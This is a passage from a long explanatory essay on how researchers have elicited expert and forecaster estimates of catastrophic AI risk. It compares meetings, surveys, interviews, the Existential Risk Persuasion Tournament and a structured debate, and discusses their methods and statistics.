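AI was the only one of the eight causes with the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction. The respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. The published results don't include their reasons, which someone could have asked about in a meeting.

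Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each person's answer as a dot, so readers can see how much the respondents disagreed. They advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some people may have meant zero by a blank, and they don't state how many people took part.

The two documents can't show that AI researchers were much less worried than the people at Oxford, though they may have been. According to Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the conference drew scholars from many disciplines and covered subjects from supernovae to nuclear terrorism. People who chose to attend a four-day conference on catastrophes in July presumably took them more seriously than most people do.

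The questions also differed. The AAAI panel considered whether computers would one day design more intelligent computers, while the questionnaire was about how many people superintelligent AI would kill by 2100. Someone could expect an intelligence explosion that harms nobody, or a disaster caused by a superintelligent system that people had built slowly. The two groups might even have agreed about the risk of extinction, because the chairs could still have fairly reported overall scepticism if every AAAI panellist had privately put that risk at 5%.

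### The 2025 workshop on automated AI research

By 2025 AI companies were using their own models to help develop the next ones, which made Good's idea less remote. In July of that year the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half closed-door workshop on the subject. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) says that the participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. CSET wanted to explore opposing views, so it brought together people known to disagree.

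The participants agreed that leading companies were already using their best models for research, often before releasing them. They also agreed that as AI did more of the work, people would probably understand and oversee less of it and have less time to react to new capabilities. There was broad consensus that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparations should start now. However, Toner and colleagues report that views on its likelihood diverged widely. The agreement that it was possible is therefore weak, since someone who puts the probability at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both call it possible.

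Participants with strong views on how far automation would go fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four of these pictures.

| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research | Where it leads |
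|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next | AI far surpasses people, who drop out of the research |
| Fizzle | The improvements are too small to keep driving further ones | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | AI can't do some of the tasks, and these hold up the rest | Progress stays manageable, with people closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

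Amdahl's law comes from computer science and describes how the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the tasks have to follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose AI does 80% of the research 100 times faster. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Making AI infinitely fast at those tasks would raise the speed-up only to 5. But if AI could do 99% of the work 100 times faster, research would go about 50 times faster. So two participants who agree about what AI can do today may give forecasts of research speed in a few years that differ tenfold, because one expects AI to speed up most of the remaining fifth and the other doesn't.

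### Why more evidence may not end the argument

Toner and colleagues doubt that waiting to see what happens will settle this disagreement, because people in each cluster can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. They give the example of models that struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. This suggests limited general intelligence to people who expect a plateau, while people who expect an explosion see a fault in the software around the model that developers will soon fix. When AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, people who expect an explosion see the process speeding up, but people who expect a plateau reply that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check.

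Bayes' rule shows why such evidence has little effect:

new odds of an explosion = old odds × (probability of the evidence if an explosion is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

If someone thinks the evidence was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1, and neither that evidence nor more of the same kind will change their odds.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI did by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. This increase is hard to reconcile with an early plateau, but someone who expects a later one can still argue that the remaining 74% is a different kind of work.

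Other measurements might better distinguish between the two views. Chan and colleagues discuss the returns to research effort, *r*, which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with substantial uncertainty, and say that data on how companies divide their research spending would improve these estimates. A well-measured value of 0.5 would be evidence against an explosion. But *r* describes what happens after full automation, so even a high value wouldn't be evidence against the view that some tasks will always need a person.

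Despite their doubts, the workshop participants wanted more data, and they listed and ranked possible indicators. Toner and colleagues publish 14 of these and mark three as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the pace of AI research, and the impressions of AI researchers. Collecting the last is a form of expert elicitation, so the evidence would still rely partly on opinion.

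### What participants learn from each other

A questionnaire asking the same people for the probability of an intelligence explosion would have given CSET a median, but probably not the four pictures, because survey designers have to know what a disagreement is before they can ask about it. Participants also disagreed about a later step in the causal chain. Some found it obvious that an AI system able to automate AI research would soon be good at most other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the real world. If the second group is right, governments would have some time between an intelligence explosion inside a company and its effects outside.

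Discussion can raise objections that the organisers haven't thought of. Participants at CSET generally favoured more transparency from AI companies, but some who had worked in government spoke well of what companies already shared informally. A legal duty to disclose might reduce this sharing, because companies would give their lawyers more say over it.

Surveys can miss such objections. Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president and a member of the 2009 panel, read AI Impacts' 2023 questionnaire and declined to answer it. He told Scientific American that to answer some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. In AI Impacts' results, he is one of thousands who didn't reply. In a meeting, he could have challenged the assumption, and the other participants would have had to defend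 or drop it.

Toner and colleagues say that discussions at the CSET workshop also led to an article in which prominent members of both camps set out what they agreed on. The camps' published forecasts had made them look further apart than they were.

### What a meeting report leaves out

Fourteen people wrote the CSET report, and they thank six other participants who contributed a great deal but were unable to help write it. One of the six is Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of numerical estimates of AI risk and has argued in print for the slower view of AI progress. The 14 authors include Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. The report presents Kapoor's position fairly fully and adapts two of his diagrams. There's no sign that he objected to the text, but other people chose how to word his view.

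Neither report gives the number of people who held each view. The CSET report uses "some", "several" and "broad consensus" much as the AAAI report does, and it doesn't give the number of attendees. A participant who stays silent may agree, have no opinion, or not want to contradict a possible employer, and a note-taker can't tell which. Neither report records who spoke most, which matters because Becker and colleagues found that talkative members can steer a group without being more accurate.

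*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (National Academies, 2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, handles disagreement differently, by attributing many arguments to named speakers. Readers can then judge whether those speakers were in a position to know. Naming speakers probably also makes them more careful, and it records nothing about people who only listened.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published by experts who had met in Singapore in late April 2025, quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on loss of control within the next several years. According to the report, some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This range is more informative than "overall skepticism", but the quotation doesn't show what the people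 in Singapore thought. Outsiders know about the mood there mainly from Max Tegmark, one of the organisers, who said in The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025) that many participants had told him they felt hopeful again.

A short anonymous vote would fill most of these gaps. If each AAAI panellist had written down a probability before and after the meeting, the chairs could have plotted the 50 answers as dots, as Sandberg and Bostrom did with theirs, without naming the panellists.

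### Asking researchers in private

In August and September 2025, a few weeks after the CSET workshop, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers individually about the same subject for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 people and spoke to 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The interviewers gave everyone the same definitions, promised anonymity, and let participants review their quotes before publication.

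The interviews revealed a pressure on academics that would be hard to observe in a meeting. A doctoral student said academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. Every participant at the companies reported regular discussions of the subject, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. In a mixed workshop, academics might therefore express less worry than they feel. Company staff might also express less doubt than they feel, though the interviews provide no direct evidence of that. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

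Of the 25 participants, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues found seven participants through the participants' own papers on the subject, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. In the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers described earlier, only 3% named existential risk in answer to an open question. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that share was similar in universities and industry, and a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The two results are compatible, because the interviewers chose people who had thought about the subject and asked them about it directly.

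Counts from interviews also depend on how the researchers classify what people say. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use, but in the main text they report that 20 people addressed the question clearly and half of those expected this. The difference may come from the six who gave conditional answers. Field worked out the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the answers for the charts, so the reliability of the categories could not be checked against a second human coder's decisions.

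The interviews and the CSET workshop found similar patterns of agreement and disagreement. In both, nearly everyone accepted that AI might improve itself, people disagreed about how fast and how far this would go, and many preferred transparency to fixed limits on what companies may build. This is weak evidence that discussion didn't lead the workshop's participants to an unusual position. But the interviews and the workshop involved different people, some of whom may have read the same papers or known each other.

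Field and colleagues could compare the views of company researchers and academics, which Toner and colleagues don't do. But because the interviews were private, the interviewees couldn't respond to each other. When one called the path to automated research clear and another saw major obstacles, Field had to work out for himself where they differed, whereas at the CSET workshop they could have questioned each other.

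Other researchers have used interviews for similar reasons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, conducted to capture ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey. Interviews suit that purpose, but 17 AI safety specialists can't represent people who think the field is misguided.

### Few focus groups

Focus groups with AI researchers on catastrophic risk appear to be very rare. The closest published example, *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), deals with a different hazard, AI systems that seem human. The study used seven remote sessions in October and November 2023, one for each of six job roles and one for a mixture of roles. Three or four moderators led each session. They introduced the subject, then asked participants whether they agreed with certain statements, for example that humanlike AI brought new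 risks to their work.

The mixed session came first, and it drifted from the participants' own experience to subjects such as regulation outside the United States. The single-role sessions stayed closer to common tasks and shared problems. This is only weak evidence against putting virologists and machine-learning engineers in the same room, because there was only one mixed session and the moderators had not yet had any practice. The discussion of foreign regulation was also a distraction only because the study was about daily work, and it might have been the most useful part of a panel on catastrophic risk.

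Focus groups may be scarce because of the field's research habits. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds that qualitative and participatory research is better established in AI ethics than in AI safety. AI safety researchers often have technical training, and many will know how to test a model but not how to moderate a discussion. A useful first study would include several sessions with company researchers, several with academics and several with both, followed by a private interview with each participant. If the academics expressed more worry in the interviews than in the mixed sessions, that would be the first direct evidence that AI experts hold back in front of one another.

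## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament online from June to October 2022, and kept the records that were missing from the meetings at Asilomar and Georgetown. Each participant gave private estimates before talking to anyone, argued in writing for up to four months, and then gave final estimates. The organisers hoped that subject experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, but they mostly didn't.

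Ezra Karger, who organised the tournament with Philip Tetlock and others, explains its origins in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When he and Tetlock applied for a grant in 2021, the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own probabilities for various disasters. Many people cited Ord's figures, although they were one person's opinion. Karger found little else beyond a few think-tank reports and a survey that people at a conference had filled in quickly, probably the Oxford questionnaire of 2008.

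### Who took part

The institute wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged the applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. They selected 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. The other 89 participants were superforecasters, who had earned the title in Tetlock's earlier research by accurately forecasting events such as foreign elections over a year or two.

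Karger calls the tournament's experts a convenience sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. AI Impacts drew its respondents from a list of published authors, so readers at least know which population they came from. Karger would like a future tournament to draw its experts from a known population too.

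Participants were also self-selected. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and that they would rather do crosswords or read. He suspects that some of the most worried experts also stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. If both happened often, the tournament lost people from both extremes and understated the disagreement between the two groups. The many effective altruists among the experts may have made the groups look further apart, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

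Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to reward accurate answers to questions that would resolve by then. It used a proper scoring rule to calculate the bonuses, so participants could expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believed. Even so, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

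### What participants did and saw

| Stage | Who worked together | What participants saw before answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | No other participant's forecasts |
| 2 | Superforecasters with superforecasters, experts with experts from all fields | Their teammates' forecasts and reasons |
| 3 | Superforecasters and experts in mixed teams | The forecasts and reasons of people from both groups |
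| 4 | The same mixed teams | What other teams had forecast |

Participants gave probabilities and wrote rationales at every stage, and could revise both. Everyone had to estimate the chance of human extinction and of a lesser catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, overall and from particular causes such as AI and nuclear war. They also received a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much developers would spend training their largest AI system.

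The organisers spent about six months defining their terms, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years (about 800 million people in 2022), and extinction as an event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. A disaster that left only 50,000 people alive would have counted as a catastrophe but not as extinction. Permanent disempowerment, which AI Impacts' question includes, would have counted as neither.

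### The estimates before and after

The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The expert estimates for a particular cause come from specialists in that field, and those for all causes come from all the experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, first private estimate | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI, final estimate | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, final estimate | 2% | 12% |
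| Extinction caused by nuclear war, final estimate | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, final estimate | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause, final estimate | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, final estimate | 9% | 20% |

How much the groups' forecasts of extinction from AI converged depends on how one measures the gap. The difference halved, from 5.5 percentage points before discussion to 2.6 afterwards. The ratio shrank less, from 12 to about 8. On the logarithm-of-odds scale from the first section, the gap fell by 18%, from 2.54 to 2.09.

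The superforecasters' estimate fell by about a quarter, moving further from the experts' original estimate. If the groups had been persuading each other, it should have risen. All of the convergence came from the experts lowering their estimate. The superforecasters may have persuaded the experts without being persuaded themselves, but something that lowered everyone's estimates would explain the figures equally well. Karger suggests that the news may have done so, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time.

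Dropout could also have lowered the experts' median without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nine experts begin with estimates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 30%, whose median is 6%. If the four most worried leave, the median falls to 2%. Karger thinks the people who left would have changed their estimates little, and he trusts the final figures. But he accepts that dropout was a big problem for measuring change.

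The convergence between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI-caused extinction was statistically significant at the 5% level, but only if each participant's forecast is treated as independent. Participants had argued in teams for weeks, so their forecasts weren't independent, and Karger advises against putting much weight on the result. The tournament also had no comparison group that reconsidered the questions alone for four months, so it can't show how much of any change came from discussion.

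In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially moved the other. This is a fair summary for the superforecasters but a little strong for the experts, since a fall from 6% to 3% would halve the benefit a government expects from reducing the risk.

Both groups' estimates are less certain than the gap between them. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median for AI extinction was 2%, between the two groups. As described in the section on surveys, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower, when people saw examples of rare events. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been using the number to say "very unlikely" without having a particular probability in mind. At the time of the interview,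 nobody had repeated the test on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities. Even if the examples affected them much less than the public, their answers could still change by more than the eightfold difference between the groups.

Karger therefore doesn't recommend averaging the two medians, since the true risk may not lie between them. He suggests that policy analysts try both figures and check whether their conclusion holds. For example, in a population of eight billion, a programme that cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth would save an expected 24 million lives on the experts' figure and 3 million on the superforecasters'. If the programme is worth its cost on both figures, the analyst doesn't need to choose between them.

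### Paying for answers that nobody can check

A bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate few people, so the organisers asked for three answers to each long-run question. Participants first gave their own belief, which was unrewarded, and the published medians are mostly medians of these beliefs. They then predicted separately what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say, and earned money if these predictions were close.

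The institute's researchers had some evidence that such rewards improve accuracy. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them questions whose answers would soon be known. They paid one group for being close to the truth, paid another for being close to the forecasts of a set of superforecasters, and gave the third no reward for accuracy. The first two groups did about equally well, and both were more accurate than the third.

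However, that experiment used short-run questions, on which superforecasters are known to be accurate. Someone who predicts the superforecasters' answer well will therefore usually be close to the truth. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are accurate about extinction from AI, so a participant could predict their median perfectly and still be far off about the risk.

The tournament's results show that it rewarded participants for knowing what each group thought. A participant who predicted 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts would have earned the full reward for both, although the two numbers can't both be the right answer to the same question. The 2022 proposal by Karger and colleagues avoids this problem by assigning people to teams at random, so neither team has a known leaning for the other to exploit. In the tournament, by contrast, everyone knew that one target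 group consisted of people who study the danger for a living.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risks. Karger and colleagues add that people who believed strongly in AI risk expected others' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. These findings might suggest that the less worried participants were better forecasters in general, and there is some evidence that people who predict others' views well also do well on short-run questions.

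But the pattern could arise even if everyone had equally good judgement, because people often assume that others think much as they do. Suppose the group's median estimate is 3%, and everyone guesses that the median is halfway between its true value and their own estimate. Someone who believes 1% will guess 2% and miss by one percentage point, while someone who believes 31% will guess 17% and miss by 14. The more worried participant does worse only because their estimate is further from the median, and this doesn't show whether their estimate is correct.

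### Why so few people changed their minds

In theory, people who start from the same assumptions and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule can't keep disagreeing once they all know one another's estimates. The participants kept disagreeing, so at least one of these conditions must not have held.

There is good evidence that the superforecasters and AI experts started from different assumptions. Their forecasts of how capable AI would become were fairly close. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and the experts expected this by 2038. The groups differed much more on how such systems would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before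 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. When the institute asked the superforecasters after the tournament to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median probability of human extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

People who feared AI also tended to fear pandemics and nuclear war. Karger reads this as a sign that participants had general views about how fragile the world is, although he notes that a person might also expect AI to make the other dangers worse. If he is right, an argument about language models would do little to settle the disagreement, which was about whether governments and companies usually deal with dangers in time. The two groups gave nearly the same tiny probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, for which the record goes back millions of years. This suggests that the experts don't simply exaggerate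 every small risk.

Distrust of the other side's expertise probably played a part too, but the evidence is anecdotal. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that the book was merely one philosopher's opinion. Such exchanges were repeated without being resolved. A superforecaster who was worried about AI wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many of his colleagues saw recent progress as another round of hype. A more sceptical participant complained that most of the worried participants understood the technology only superficially. If each side thought the other lacked expertise, neither had much reason to treat the other's estimates as evidence.

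Several participants blamed weak engagement. The organisers asked them to spread their attention over many questions, and experts and superforecasters met only after months of work. Some had lost interest by then, and one found comment threads a poor substitute for a call. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, says some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. When discussion changed a forecast, it was often because someone had pointed out a fact the other person had overlooked, which fits Dalkey, Brown and Cochran's finding that new facts improve a group's answers.

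More effort might not have helped much, though. According to the institute's announcement, few minds changed even among the most active participants. This isn't conclusive, since they may have been active because they had firm views. But the longer debate that the institute later held on AI alone also produced little agreement.

The recruitment of worried experts can explain why the groups started far apart, but not by itself why they stayed apart. Karger defends the experts' figures on the grounds that they resemble those from earlier surveys of experts. AI Impacts' medians of 5% to 10% are of the same order of magnitude, although its question covers more outcomes and isn't limited to this century. Selection may also have made the experts harder to persuade, because many had probably met the standard objections long before the tournament. In the preceding year, 44% of the experts had spent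 more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

The order of the stages may also have encouraged loyalty to one's own group, because participants worked with people like themselves before they met the other side. One participant later wondered whether these team identities had made people stubborn. The organisers could have tested this by putting a random half of the participants straight into mixed teams, but everyone went through the stages in the same order. If discussion among like-minded people had pushed each group towards its own extreme, the experts' estimates should have risen and the superforecasters' should have fallen. Both had fallen by the end, so the experts' estimates don't fit this pattern unless the mixed teams reversed an earlier rise.

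Karger and colleagues favour the explanation mentioned in the first section, that people search more freely for confirming evidence when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. As support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts on long-run questions but not on short-run questions, which the institute would score. However, this is only indirect evidence about why discussion changed so few minds, because it concerns how extreme the forecasts were and not how readily people revised them.

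### What the tournament shows about conformity

In Asch's experiments, participants conformed to a unanimous group about a third of the time, even though they could see the correct answer. Nobody can check the risk of human extinction from AI this way, yet the tournament's superforecasters slightly lowered their estimates of it after learning that specialists' estimates were several times higher. This is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to conform to the specialists.

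Participants could still have felt pressure from their own team. People usually care most about the approval of those they identify with, so an expert who found the superforecasters persuasive might have hesitated to say so in front of other experts. The prizes may have added to this pressure because teammates awarded them, which gave participants who wanted one a financial reason to write what their teammates would like to read, whether or not it was true.

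Pressure to agree within teams can coexist with resistance between groups, since people trying to stay in step with their own team will find it hard to move towards another group. Navajas and colleagues detected something similar in Buenos Aires by comparing the spread of answers within and between their groups of five. The same comparison after the tournament's second stage would show whether each team had settled on its own number. It would not show whether members had given in or learned from each other, but the rationales might help with that.

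### A very long record of reasons

The participants wrote more than five million words, and the institute's report runs to about 800 pages with 2,000 footnotes. Analysts read the discussions and summarised the main points of dispute about AI. The more worried participants expected progress to continue, doubted that developers could make AI systems share human values, and thought people would use powerful systems even if they were dangerous. The less worried participants expected progress to slow down, were more hopeful about controlling the systems, and trusted regulation or collective action to keep the riskiest ones out of use. Karger warns that this summary depends on the judgement of the people who wrote it, as does the CSET report's account of its workshop. In this case, though, another team could check the summary against the original discussions and each participant's probability estimate.

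The forecasters' reasons may turn out to be more useful than their numbers. Karger describes how American intelligence agencies tried similar forecasting systems and got accurate forecasts, but left them out of their internal reports. This was partly because decision-makers wanted explanations and weren't ready to rely on a probability alone.

Karger, though, came to favour individual surveys for later work. He would also ask fewer questions and have someone structure any debate. For a new study of nuclear risk, the institute chose to survey about 100 experts, perhaps with a second survey, instead of running another four months of online discussion. Karger reasoned that because views had barely moved, the first estimates were valuable in themselves, and they were much easier to collect without losing half the experts. That makes sense if the aim is a set of probabilities, but a survey without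 discussion would have to ask for written reasons to give policymakers the explanations they want.

### Scoring the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three of the measures are MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

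| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results gives 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four, so they are far from independent. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts' view by a factor of only about 2 to 4.

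The experts' lead on AI may also reflect a habit of expecting fast technological change, which happened to be right for AI but was wrong for climate technology. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to fall to $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters said $4.50, but it was actually $7.50.

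Over all 38 questions, neither group was clearly more accurate than the other, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it also beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. Taking a median improves accuracy even when people have never spoken to one another, so this gain isn't evidence that discussion helps. The tournament's short-run questions can't show whether it does, because too few people answered them both at the start and at the end to measure any change.

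The most relevant result for the extinction estimates is that forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. In 2024, Karger had expected something like this because people who disagreed strongly about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years.

The underestimates of AI progress still give some reason to think that the superforecasters' 0.38% was too low. Someone who now expects dangerous AI sooner than they did before should usually raise their estimate of the risk by 2100. The superforecasters' answers suggest that the adjustment would be modest, since even when they assumed general AI by 2070, their estimate rose only to 1%, a third of the experts' figure. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most of them hadn't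 changed their minds.

More questions will resolve in 2030, and some will separate the groups better. For example, the experts gave a 9% probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1. Humanity's survival until 2100 would favour the superforecasters even less, by under 1.03 to 1, because they gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by then and the AI experts gave 97%.

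## A structured debate between people concerned and sceptical about AI risk

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may have failed to persuade each other because they didn't engage closely enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation by having 22 people with opposing views spend eight weeks on AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

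The debate was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which scientists who disagree jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Those tests usually produce data. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 participants that tested rival hypotheses about whether political ideology affects how well people revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Nobody can run such a test on extinction by 2100, so the institute asked its participants to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

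### Who took part and what they did

The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, put the probability of extinction caused by AI below 1%, and stood out for their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each to give a probability above 10%. It began looking for them by getting recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

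Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Before the debate, the institute asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and related material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The institute did not assign the concerned participants equivalent sceptical reading. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptical case persuades concerned people.

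Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on points of disagreement and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change those views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

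### How far the estimates moved

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but by only 8% on the log-odds scale. Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

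Even this modest convergence may have had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this reaction was why. Only one gave a reason that clearly sounds like it came from an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. But the effects of news and argument are hard to separate. One of the three who cited the policy response went from 21% to 18% after thinking more deeply about regulation, and the sceptics had been arguing that society would respond to danger.

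Like the 2022 tournament, the study had no comparison group that could separate these causes, such as people who read the same material but didn't debate. With only 11 people on each side, one or two people changing their minds can also shift a median noticeably.

The choice of participants probably made persuasion harder. The sceptics had already had one long debate with worried experts and still gave low probabilities, so the institute was selecting partly for resistance to the case for concern. It didn't invite people in the middle, who might have been easier to persuade. The result shows that committed opponents are hard to persuade, but a typical AI researcher or civil servant might react differently to the same arguments.

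Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably change participants' minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their adversary had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### How to calculate what a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on.

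For each crux, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their estimate of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers worked out the estimate for a "no" from these figures. For example, a concerned participant whom the report calls Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. Riley saw a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would say by 2030 that their own estimate had halved. In that case, Riley's estimate would fall to 15%. For the figures to be consistent, the estimate after a "no" must satisfy

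0.30 = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × *x*

which gives *x* = 33.75%.

The value of a crux is the amount of uncertainty that a person expects its answer to remove. The study's figures match the standard measure from information theory, in which the uncertainty of a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

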